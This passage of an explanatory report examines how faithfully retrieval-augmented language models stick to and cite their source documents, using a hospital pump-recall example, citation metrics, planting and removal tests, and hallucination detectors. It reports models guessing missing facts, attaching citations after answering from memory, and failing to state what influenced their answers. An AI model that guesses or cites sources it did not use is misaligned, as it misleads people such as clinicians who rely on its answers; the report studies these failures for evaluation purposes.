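Vectara sorted its articles into ten groups by length and found that hallucination rates generally rose with length. Rates were also higher for difficult articles than for easy ones. Models may well lose track of long or dense text, but the study's design can't establish that this is the cause. Summaries could be up to a fifth as long as the article, so longer articles allowed longer summaries. A longer summary makes more claims, so it is more likely to contain at least one unsupported claim even if the error rate per claim stays the same.

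Tests that ask questions avoid this problem. In the study of 26 models mentioned earlier, accuracy fell as the context grew, which is stronger evidence that length itself reduces accuracy. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an older experiment, also provides stronger evidence. It kept the amount of text fixed and moved the passage containing the answer. The models of that time did best when that passage was near the beginning or the end. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5 did worse than with no documents at all, so the irrelevant passages had misled it. Newer models handle long inputs far better, so this result doesn't show how large the effect is in them.

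In a private collection, the distracting passages often closely resemble the right one. They may come from last year's policy, the record of another patient with the same surname, or a draft. P4 is more dangerous than a random page from the hospital's archive because it answers the question.

### Guessing when the evidence is missing

When the context does not settle a question, a model can decline or guess, and models differ widely in how often they decline. In one test in the FACTS suite, models answer hard questions using a web search tool, and wrong answers and refusals are counted separately. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of the questions correctly, declined 4.4% and got about 12% wrong. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 69.8% correctly, but it declined 22.2% and so got only 8% wrong. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, Claude declined about three in four, compared with about one in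 four for Gemini.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, found a similar divide with no documents or search involved. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Anthropic's models had the three lowest rates, with Claude 4.5 Haiku at 28%. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times Haiku's. xAI's Grok 4 had the most correct answers. A buyer who looks only at the percentage correct will tend to choose a model that guesses.

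Software around the model can prevent some guesses. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) describes a question-answering system that the Danish national encyclopedia runs over about 240,000 articles. The system declines to answer whenever its search returns no relevant document. With combined keyword and embedding search, it would decline 27.8% of real users' questions. This rule doesn't help the nurse, because her search does return relevant passages, and a model might still fill in the one date missing from them.

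### Reasoning that adds inferences

Vectara's results suggest that models which reason before answering are less faithful. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a rate above 10%, while DeepSeek-V3.2's was among the lowest. One explanation is that a reasoning model works out consequences of the text and includes some of them in the summary. When summarising P1, P2 and P3, it might add that the notice was late. That follows from the passages, so it is supported under the definition used here, but it breaks Vectara's instruction not to infer.

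The pattern does not hold on the other tests. On FACTS, GPT-5, a reasoning model, scored 69.6%, while GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, scored 45.6%. But two other OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, scored 36.2% and 29.3%, at or near the bottom of the table. On Tamber and colleagues' tests, o3-mini set to high reasoning effort was among the most faithful models, and it ranked ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash even when Gemini 2.0 Flash was the judge.

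Reasoning is therefore the least well established of these causes. The models differ in age, size and training as well as in whether they reason, and Vectara's prompt penalises valid deductions that FACTS would accept. A cleaner experiment would run one model with reasoning on and off, and have people sort the additional statements marked as errors into sound inferences and inventions. If most were sound, a hospital might want them, as long as the answer showed the steps.

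### Whether public benchmarks predict behaviour on private files

Keeping a benchmark's material secret does not make it a test on private documents. Vectara does not publish its articles, but the samples it has shown come from a news site and a published chip manual. FACTS holds back part of its prompts so that developers cannot train on them, but its documents come from the web. A model may have been trained on many of these texts, or on others about the same events, but not on the hospital's recall file.

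Models could be more or less faithful to private documents than to public ones. With public text, a detail that a model adds from training may also be in the document, which can make the model look more faithful than it is. With private text, the model has no such memory to draw on, and a date it guesses is right only by luck. But memory can also conflict with the document, and this happens less often when the model knows nothing about the subject. *ClashEval* found that models follow the text more readily when they are unsure, which suggests that a model should stick closer to a private file than to a Wikipedia article, at least when the file contains the answer. When it doesn't, models probably do worse with private files.

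The FACTS scores offer a little indirect evidence that grounding scores don't mainly reflect what models already know. One of the four tests measures how many obscure facts a model can recall without documents, and its scores don't closely match the grounding scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled 30.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 76.4%, yet they were level on grounding. OpenAI's o3 recalled 57.1% and did badly on grounding. This is mildly reassuring for anyone applying the scores to private text, although every document in the grounding test was public.

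A direct test would compare the same models' error rates on matched public and private documents, using questions of the same type and difficulty. No such comparison appears to have been published. The altered texts in *ClashEval* are a partial substitute, since no model can have memorised a changed dose. However, these texts contradict facts the model learned in training, while most facts in a private file were never in the training data.

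Some measurements cover private files alone. The developers' estimates for Stanford's ChatEHR, given earlier, are in errors per patient summary. Public leaderboards report the share of summaries with an error, and the estimates can't be converted to that share without knowing how the errors are distributed across summaries. In the estimates, contradictions were about twice as common as inventions, so a hospital that checks only for made-up facts would miss most of the errors.

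The choice of test questions can distort an evaluation as much as the choice of documents. Hussain and Nielbo tested the Danish encyclopedia with real queries from its logs and with queries that a language model had written from the articles. With the invented queries, more than 90% of searches appeared to need a resource-intensive extra step, in which a language model rewrites the query before the search, compared with only 27.8% with the real ones. Real users typed a few keywords, with a median of 5.5 words, while the invented queries were mostly longer and used a richer vocabulary. Both tests used the same collection, so the wrong conclusion came from the invented queries alone.

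A hospital choosing a system therefore has to run its own trial, using its own files and questions its staff have asked. Some of those questions, like the nurse's about the recall, should have no answer in the files the asker is allowed to read.

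## Whether a cited passage supports the claim, and whether the model used it

A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the claim. A citation can therefore be wrong even when the claim is true, as with claim (c), where the hospital's answer cites P2 for a date that P2 does not give. Correctness does not depend on how the model came to write the claim, so anyone who has the answer and the passage can judge it.

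### Citation precision and recall

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that gives each answer two citation scores. One of these, citation recall, is the share of statements that have at least one citation and are implied by their cited passages, read together.

Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute something. A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if the cited passage does not support the statement by itself and the statement's other citations still support it. ALCE checks support with a detector, a program that judges whether one text implies another.

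ALCE scores whole sentences. Treating each of the hospital's five claims as a sentence gives these scores:

| Claim | Cited passage | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Wards must hear within 24 hours of the warning | P1 | 1 | 1 |
| (b) The notice went out on 4 March | P2 | 1 | 1 |
| (c) The warning came on 27 February | P2 | 0 | 0 |
| (d) The pump is the most common in Europe | None | 0 | – |
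| (e) The notice was late | None | 0 | – |
| Score | | 2/5 = 0.4 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

Recall and precision are the same for the nurse and an investigator because they depend only on the passages cited, whereas faithfulness was 0.4 for the nurse and 0.8 for an investigator. An investigator's assistant could do better by citing P3 for claim (c), and P1, P2 and P3 for claim (e), which would give a recall of 4/5 and a precision of 6/6.

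Gao and colleagues chose not to penalise a second passage that supports a statement by itself, because people also cite several sources for important claims. But the rule gives odd results for conclusions drawn from several passages. Suppose the answer also cited P4, the outdated draft, for claim (e). The notice was late on either date, so the conclusion survives if P2 or P4 is removed. The rule therefore marks both as irrelevant, although (e) would have no support if both were gone. (ALCE allows at most three citations per statement, which would rule out this particular case.)

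An answer can have high precision even when its important claims have no citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, by Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, gives the example of a question about how long a character called Gabby was in a coma. The answer cites passages for the word "novel" and for the book's title, but none for "three months", the fact the user asked for. The hospital's answer has the same fault, since claim (e), which answers the nurse's question, has no citation.

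### Rates in search engines

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) is the best-known early audit of citations. The researchers put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that write answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Human annotators found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These figures are now dated, but the study also found that answers people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspected that some engines copied closely from web pages, which made their citations accurate but their answers less useful.

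The more recent *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) paired claims from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the YouTube videos cited for them, giving 11,943 pairs. Three judge models compared each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and date. They rated 3.7% to 18.7% of the claims unsupported, depending on the judge and the subject. GPT-5.2, the strictest judge, mostly flagged overstatement. The two more lenient judges mostly flagged details, such as an exact date or a name, that did not appear in the video's text.

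Some of those details may have been visible on screen. When the researchers gave one judge the video itself for about a thousand pairs, the share judged supported rose from 50% to 62.6%.

The video audit measures something close to citation precision, because it includes only claims that cite exactly one video. It would have excluded an uncited claim such as (d). The newer rates look better than those in Liu and colleagues' study, where 25.5% of citations failed to support their sentence, but the two studies used different kinds of source and different judges.

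### Citation faithfulness

A model can cite a passage that supports a claim without having used the passage to produce it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if it meets three conditions:

- the passage was among those retrieved for the model;
- the passage supports the claim;
- the passage had a causal effect on the claim.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for Germany's capital, answers "Berlin", and cites a passage that says Berlin is the capital. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the passage. If the model answered from parametric memory and then looked for a passage that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalization, and it produces the same text on the screen as a faithful citation.

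In the hospital's answer, the date in claim (b) cannot have come from training, so unless the model guessed, it came from P2, the only passage that gives 4 March. Claim (a) is harder to trace because many hospitals may have a 24-hour rule, and a model could write that sentence from memory and attach P1 afterwards. Private facts are therefore easier to trace than general ones, at least when only one passage contains them.

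*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) uses "citation faithfulness" in a weaker sense, to mean that the cited text supports the answer, which this report calls citation correctness. It reports a score of 0.417 for GPT-5.5 on scientific questions, compared with 0.758 for a pipeline built to correct answers and citations. The paper concludes that GPT-5.5 answered mainly from what it had learned in training. That may be true, but a model that misread its passages would also score low.

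Asking a model what it used is not enough to establish whether it used a cited passage. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) gave models questions together with a user's suggested answer and told them to end by stating what they had relied on. To find out whether the suggestion had influenced a response, the researchers generated four answers to the same question without it. Eleven leading models scored low at reporting this influence, although nearly all their responses contained a readable statement. The experiment tested users' suggestions rather than retrieved passages, so it is only indirect evidence about citations.

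### Citing during writing, citing afterwards, and quoting

Most systems either have the model write citations along with the answer or add them in a separate step afterwards. A citation added later cannot show how the model reached the claim, so Wallat and colleagues regard this method as unfaithful by design. The method can still produce correct citations.

How well citations support a model's claims depends on what the model saw before it wrote. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer ambiguous factual questions from five Wikipedia passages, citing them as it wrote. Citation recall was 73.6% and precision 72.5%. They also had it answer from memory, then attached the most similar passage to each sentence. The answers were almost as accurate, but citation recall and precision both fell to 26.7%. Evidently, a similarity search may not find a supporting passage even when a sentence is true.

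Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, found that the evidence on balance favoured adding citations after writing an answer rather than during it. They compared four methods of each approach on four datasets, nearly all with the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. On a fact-checking dataset, citing during writing was more accurate (94% against 75% on a score that combines precision and recall), but it included only 27% of the expected citations, against 74% for citing afterwards. Human reviewers found every claim properly supported in 78% of the answers cited afterwards and 69% of those cited during writing. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses. They did not measure whether a cited passage influenced the claim.

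Even when a model writes citations along with its answer, the cited passage may not have influenced the answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B as it answered one-fact questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which changed the model's tendency to start a citation. A large part of the effect came from an early step that matched a name in the question, such as "Uganda", with the same name in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the main influences. The process that triggers a citation can therefore run in parallel with the one that produces the answer, without depending on it.

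This result comes from one small model answering very simple questions. If larger models use a similar shortcut, a hospital's files would be a hard case for them, because every passage about the recall names the same pump.

Verbatim quotation is a stricter method. The system has to show the exact words that support each claim, and a program can confirm that those words occur in the source. For claim (b), the quotation would be the sentence in P2 that gives the date. For claim (c), P2 would offer nothing suitable to quote, so a reader could see the mistake.

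An exact quotation can still fail to fully support the claim it accompanies. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested fourteen models on 222 clinical questions about four medical guidelines. Most of the models attached verbatim quotations to more than 90% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0%, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. In the other cases, the quotation was exact but lacked some detail of the claim. A hospital that checked only whether quotations were genuine would miss most of these failures.

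*ACL-Verbatim* (2026) answers questions about research papers using only passages quoted from them, so it writes no new claims that could go beyond the source. The user has to draw any conclusions. The nurse would receive the 24-hour rule and the date of the notice, and perhaps the outdated date from P4, which is just as easy to quote.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues devised a test for post-rationalization that needs no access to the inside of the model. Applied to the hospital's answer, it would work like this:

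1. The model answers from its passages and cites P2 for claim (b), that the recall notice went out on 4 March.
2. The tester copies a few words of the claim, such as "recall notice went out", to the end of a passage the model did not cite for it, such as P1.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered context, which still includes P2.
4. The tester checks whether the model now cites P1 for claim (b).

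P1 still does not show when the notice went out, so a citation based on meaning should stay with P2. If it moves to P1, matching words were enough to change the citation.

Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer with citations. The questions were real Google queries that Wikipedia can answer. When they planted the words in a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 55% for documents the model had already cited for something else, and 57% for documents it had marked as relevant but not cited.

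The last figure is the source of the often-repeated claim that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. It is the share of cases in which the model cited a relevant document after someone had tampered with it, not the share of the model's ordinary citations that were post-rationalized. It also counts only the reruns in which the model repeated its original statement, which were only 63–70% of all reruns.

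Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

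Their main addition was a control. A citation might move for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so they compared each altered context with the same context without those words:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero by construction. Removing the planted words restores the original context, and the model, which always picks its most probable next word, then repeats its original answer. The main results therefore needed no correction:

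| Dataset | Source of passages | Citations that moved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

The control matters much more for passages the model had already cited for another claim. If a tester counts any citation of such a passage, the rate without planting is 100%, because the tester chose the passage for having been cited. A rate of 79–90% after planting therefore doesn't show that planting had an effect. Counting only citations for the claim in question avoids this error and leaves an effect of 11–20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues' 55% concerns the same type of passage. They describe counting citations for the specific statement, so their figure need not contain this error, but they had no control that would reveal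 it.

Counting different sets of reruns explains only part of the gap between 57% and 14.0% on Natural Questions. If citations moved in 57% of the reruns that repeated the statement and in no others, the rate over all reruns would still be 36–40%. The models, the prompts and the choice of planted words also differed, and the two studies don't show how much each difference contributed.

Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The agents were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, regardless of which passage they cited. None improved on the original model, and one, R-Search, was 3.0 percentage points worse on RAGTruth. The study could only detect changes of about seven points or more, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' search and gave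 every model the same five passages. This made the comparison fair, but it differed from how the agents had been trained to work.

Testing a 7-billion-parameter model is enough to show that the behaviour exists and that this kind of training does not remove it in one family of models, but not how often current leading models do the same. Greater size alone probably doesn't protect against this, since the much larger Command R+ had a higher rate, but both models are old. The rates also varied fivefold between datasets, so a hospital could not assume that any of them applies to its own files.

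The meaning of a moved citation is also somewhat uncertain. After planting, the altered passage does contain words from the claim, and Khan and Bhuyan concede that citing it might count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check a sample by hand. A citation that does not move proves little, since the model may have answered from memory and cited the right passage both times.

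### Attribution by removal

If a passage caused a claim, removing it should make the model less likely to write that claim. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to attribute statements to sources. The paper distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that led the model to make it, and its method looks for the latter. The method can therefore find a passage that the model misread, which a search for supporting text would miss.

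Suppose that the nurse's context contains P1, P2 and P4, and that the model has written "4 March". The tester removes one passage at a time and measures how probable the same words still are. The probabilities here are invented:

| Passage removed | Probability of "4 March" | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
| P1 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| P2 | 0.02 | 3.81 |
| P4 | 0.97 | −0.07 |

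P2 is clearly responsible for the date. Removing P4 makes "4 March" slightly more likely, because P4 gives a different date. If the model had produced a claim from memory, removing any passage would make little difference.

Removing passages one at a time takes one run per passage, which is slow when the context is long. ContextCite instead removes random combinations and fits a simple formula to the results:

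log( p / (1 − p) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here p is the probability of the original words, and vᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is that source's score, and b is a constant. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method mainly on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and ran a smaller trial on one with 70 billion.

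The method fails when two passages say the same thing. Suppose a ward newsletter, P5, also reports that the notice went out on 4 March:

| Passage removed | Probability of "4 March" | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | – |
| P2 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| P5 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| P2 and P5 | 0.02 | 3.83 |

If a tester removes one passage at a time, neither seems to matter, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the date came from the model's memory. Random combinations help because some of them leave out both passages. But the formula then divides the credit between the two, so with these numbers P2 and P5 would get weights of about 3.2 and 3.1, whereas P2 would have had about 6.1 without P5.

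Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured the effect of repeated facts in long documents such as annual reports. They first hid the place that a benchmark listed as the source of a fact, and then hid every place that stated it. When the document contained a copy, 41–56% of the correct answers from four models stayed correct after the first step but not after the second. Hiding only the listed source would have made it look unnecessary for all of these answers. The numbers are small, with 25 to 32 answers per model, but the effect appeared in all four. ContextCite, run on one of the models, gave the listed source about a third of its usual score when a copy was present.

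Yuan and colleagues found a copy for about a fifth of the questions in their main sample, and for over half of those about financial reports when they pooled their samples. A hospital archive, where the same date may appear in a notice, an email and the minutes of a meeting, could well have more. They propose finding the copies automatically and hiding them all together, which recovered 78% of the difference between hiding one place and hiding every known one. This shows whether an answer depends on a fact in the documents, but not which copy the model used.

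### Whether support is enough

How the model produced a claim arguably doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the claim is true to the files. If P2 records that the notice went out on 4 March, it is good evidence for claim (b), whether or not the model used it. People also remember facts first and look up the reference afterwards. Liu and colleagues' definition of a verifiable answer requires only that its citations support it, and Saxena and colleagues' advice to add citations later makes sense only if such support is enough.

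The objection is right about claims that the reader checks, even the one about Heath Ledger, for which the model cited a cartoon. Khan and Bhuyan present this case as a failure that a careful reader might miss, but the cartoon's plot summary does not say that Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, even with the four added words. A strict check of citation correctness would have rejected the citation.

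Whether the model used the cited passage matters more for claims that nobody checks. A reader who has verified two citations may trust the other ten, assuming that the model worked from the documents throughout. But if the model answers from memory and attaches whatever passage looks similar, its memory may agree with the files on the two checked claims and not on the rest. Similarly, if an investigator's assistant takes the date of the warning from P3 but cites P2, someone tracing an error in the date will look in the wrong passage.

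Files also change. If the hospital shortens the deadline in P1 from 24 hours to 12, a model that used P1 will give the new rule, while one that relied on memory may still say 24 hours and cite P1. Before the change, both models' citations would have been correct. Wallat and colleagues list sensitivity to such changes among the conditions a faithful citation should meet. A hospital can test for it by editing P1 in a trial copy of its index and asking the question again. If a staff handbook repeats the rule, the tester has to edit that too.

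## How unsupported claims are detected

A detector compares an answer with its context and flags what the context does not support. Some detectors give a verdict on each claim, and others give one score for the whole answer. Researchers compare the results with human labels and report recall, precision and F1. Recall is the share of flawed answers that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are flawed. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. Recall and precision here are different measures from the citation recall and citation precision in the previous section.

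| Kind of detector | What it compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained checker | A claim with a passage | Thousands of labelled examples, but little computing power |
| Judge model | A claim or an answer with the context | A general language model and a prompt |
| Repeated sampling | An answer with other answers to the same question | Several more runs of the answering model |
| Internal signals | An answer with traces of how the model computed it | Access to the inside of the model |

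### Trained checkers and judge models

The oldest approach tests for entailment, meaning whether one text implies another. Researchers trained classifiers on pairs of short texts that people had labelled. These classifiers struggled with language models' sentences, which often contain several facts whose evidence is scattered across a document.

*MiniCheck* (2024) used harder training examples. GPT-4 took each fact in a human-written claim and wrote two sentences that establish the fact only when read together. It then wrote a document containing all these sentences, and other documents that no longer supported the claim because one sentence was missing. The best resulting checker, with 770 million parameters, reached 74.7% balanced accuracy on ten human-labelled datasets, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Running the whole test cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4.

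Accuracy has improved only moderately since then. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that the best checkers averaged about 79.5% in November 2026 on the same benchmark, which now has eleven datasets. On one of them, ExpertQA, *MiniCheck* scored 59.0% and *GauntletScore* 60.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Other successors are designed to explain their verdicts. *ThinknCheck* (2026), for example, trains a one-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

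A judge model needs no training, only a prompt with the context, the answer and a request for a verdict. On familiar kinds of text, it performs about as well as a trained checker such as MiniCheck. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini beat MiniCheck on five of eleven datasets, lost on five and tied on one.

Trained checkers can do much worse on unfamiliar text. *FISCAL* (2025) tested a larger, 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on claims about financial documents. Its F1 was 67.3%, and further training on financial examples raised the score to 86.4%. The gain was smaller on two financial datasets from other sources, where F1 rose from 59.7% to 70.5% and from 53.1% to 60.7%.

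*PremiseCheck* (2026) tested the same checker, MiniCheck, on comments from peer reviews of research papers, and 308 of the comments contained factual errors. MiniCheck's AUROC, the chance (in per cent) that a detector ranks a randomly chosen flawed item above a sound one, was 59.5, compared with 50 for guessing. The paper's own system scored only 63.0, so the task is hard for other detectors too. A hospital's incident reports are also unlike the news articles and web pages in most training data, and no published score measures how well a checker performs on such reports.

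### Repeated answers and signals inside the model

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, generates several answers to the same question and checks whether they agree. If the nurse's assistant invented the date of the manufacturer's warning, ten runs might well give several dates. But the method misses an error that the model repeats every time.

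Results for this method depend heavily on how researchers set it up. In a test by Yu and colleagues, it found only 14.3% of the flawed answers. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues chose a threshold that maximised F1 and found 93.8% of the flawed answers in a related dataset, but their precision was 20.9% because the detector also flagged most of the sound answers.

Agreement between answers may be more useful alongside other signals. Kaman (2026), in *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion*, combines it with the model's confidence and an entailment check against the source. The method breaks an answer into links between concepts and ranks them by risk. A reviewer who checks the riskiest 20% of links finds 60% of the unsupported ones, compared with 50% using SelfCheckGPT.

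Other detectors examine how the model computed its answer. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from each word the model writes to calculate how much every earlier word contributed to it, then builds a graph connecting each piece of the answer to the pieces of text it drew on most. Unsupported statements tend to depend less on the context than supported ones do, and more on what the model has just written. Claim (d), about the pump's popularity in Europe, would probably depend more on the answer's earlier sentences than on P1 or P2.

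A small classifier then uses the sources for each piece of the answer to classify that piece as supported or unsupported. Its F1 score was 76.6% on answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 81.8% on answers from a 13-billion-parameter one. The calculation is slow because it traces every word separately.

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, apply a similar idea to citations. At the moment when the model writes a source number, they measure four things:

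- how closely the citation matches the source text the model was attending to;
- how much attention goes to the very first token of the input, where models seem to gather information;
- how strongly the feed-forward layers, which add learned knowledge, change the model's internal state;
- whether that change points in the same direction as the one made by attention.

Correct citations came with stronger activity in the feed-forward layers. The ReDeEP study had linked such activity to hallucination, so a model's knowledge from training can apparently support a source as well as override it. FACTUM is still a weak detector. On Llama 3.1 8B its best AUROC was 73.7 and its precision was 33.4%, so about two out of three citations it flagged were correct. The test was also small, with 572 citations, 107 of them wrong.

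### Checking an answer claim by claim

Yu and colleagues' detector, RT4CHART, uses a judge model but does not ask it about the whole answer at once. It works in four stages:

1. A language model splits each sentence of the answer into self-contained claims, keeping negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may". It does not see the context yet, so the documents cannot influence how it words the claims.
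2. A program cuts the context into overlapping windows of consecutive sentences, and the judge checks every claim against every window. A claim counts as contradicted if any window contradicts it. Otherwise it counts as supported if any window supports it, and as baseless if none does.
3. The judge checks each claim again, this time against the full context. If a window supported or contradicted the claim, the judge gets that window as a hint but has to find the evidence afresh.
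4. The program combines the verdicts, and a single contradicted or baseless claim is enough to flag the answer.

The standard window is 25 sentences long and overlaps the next by 10. To see how this affects the hospital's answer, suppose each passage is one sentence, each window holds two sentences, and the context is an investigator's, containing P1, P2 and P3.

| Claim | Window 1 (P1, P2) | Window 2 (P2, P3) | After the windows | Full context |
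|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Wards must hear within 24 hours of the warning | Supported | Baseless | Supported | Supported |
| (b) The notice went out on 4 March | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| (c) The warning came on 27 February | Baseless | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| (d) The pump is the most common in Europe | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless |
| (e) The notice was late | Baseless | Baseless | Baseless | Supported |

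Claim (e) fails in both windows. Window 1 contains the 24-hour rule and the date of the notice but not the date of the warning. Window 2 contains both dates but not the rule. Only the full context has all three facts, so the claim does not pass until the third stage. A detector that stopped after the windows would flag the answer's main conclusion to the investigator as unsupported.

With the standard settings, three passages this short would fit into one window, but in real files the rule and the dates may be many pages apart. If *MiniCheck* received the passages one at a time, it would reject claim (e) however short they were, because it accepts a claim only when a single document supports it. Joining the passages into one document avoids this.

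Adding P4, the outdated draft, creates windows that contradict claim (b), and in the second stage one contradiction outweighs any amount of support. The judge can correct this when given the full context, provided P4 still contains the word "draft". Yu and colleagues report that their detector tends to flag sound answers when the context contains conflicting or repeated information. The detector also misses changes in certainty, such as when a "may" in the source becomes a plain statement in the answer.

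Splitting the answer mainly helps locate errors. Yu and colleagues also gave the same judge model the whole answer and context in a single prompt. F1 for deciding whether an answer was flawed fell only from 77.6% to 72.7%, but F1 for marking the unsupported words fell from 40.4% to 8.1%. *MiniCheck* likewise found that splitting sentences into separate facts didn't consistently improve accuracy, and that it made checking two to four times as much work. The extra work may still be worthwhile, because a reviewer told only that the recall answer contains an error would have to check all five of its claims.

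### How reliable the test labels are

Most of these results depend on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked unsupported phrases. The markings were badly incomplete. When reviewers rechecked 408 of the answers, with two people working independently, the number of marked phrases rose from 86 to 865. The new version is called RAGTruth++.

Yu and colleagues then used a language model to search 2,675 answers for further disagreements with the original labels, and two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 it flagged. Many of the errors they newly labeled are easy to overlook. In one, the source lists 100 people affected by an illness (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the answer reads "100 passengers and 5 crew". In another, a plaintiff called Joe Doe in the source becomes John Doe, probably because the second name appeared far more often in the training data of the model that wrote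 the answer.

Incomplete labels distort the scores, because finding a real but unmarked error counts as a false alarm. On RAGTruth++, RT4CHART had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 71.8%. A detector from Vectara, the company behind the leaderboard described earlier, raised no false alarms but found only 26.9% of the flawed answers. On the larger set, RT4CHART had a precision of 78.1% and a recall of 92.0%. That set's labels may favour detectors that use a language model, because a language model selected the answers for people to recheck.

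Even trained annotators often disagree about whether a source supports a statement. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues built TRIVIA+, a benchmark of 3,224 answers with contexts of up to 94,000 characters. Agreement between their annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right about 89% of the time. The final labels combine up to six votes.

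A plain judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had the highest F1 on TRIVIA+ at 69.4%, and its accuracy of 74.9% was close to that of a single annotator. In earlier studies, judge models had done worse than trained detectors. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues attribute the change to better models and their more careful prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so a current model might do better.

Errors made on purpose are far easier to detect than those a language model makes unprompted. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter detector on HaluEval, a dataset for which a language model was told to write wrong answers, and it reached an F1 of 99.6%. When trained and tested in the same way on unprompted errors, it scored 67.1% on RAGTruth and 66.3% on TRIVIA+. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the detector's threshold using the test data. An organisation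 that tests a detector by planting mistakes in its own answers could get an excellent score that is a poor guide to how the detector will perform in real use.

All the detectors did worse on TRIVIA+ when the context was long. The judge model's F1 fell from 71.2% on contexts under 1,000 characters to 62.1% on those over 5,000, and the trained detector's fell from 72.5% to 50.4%. Length may not explain the whole drop. Only 28% of the answers with long contexts were flawed, compared with 40% of those with short ones, and F1 tends to fall when errors are rarer even if the detector works equally well.

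### How often a flag is right

As errors become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of a detector's flags. Suppose a hospital's assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are flawed. Its detector catches 72% of the flawed answers, about the same recall as RT4CHART's on RAGTruth++, and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It would flag 72 flawed answers and 45 sound ones, so about 38% of its flags would be false alarms.

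| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 flawed answers | 72 | 28 |
| 900 sound answers | 45 | 855 |

Of the 117 flagged answers, 72 (62%) contain a real error. Another 28 of the 883 unflagged answers are also flawed. The detector therefore lowers the error rate from 10% among all answers to 3.2% among those that pass, so some errors still get through.

In general, if a share *p* of answers is flawed, the detector's recall is *r* and it flags a share *f* of sound answers, then

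precision = rp / ( rp + f(1 − p) )

If the assistant improves until only 2% of its answers are flawed, the same detector's precision drops to 23%. More than three out of four flags would then be false alarms, and staff might start to ignore them.

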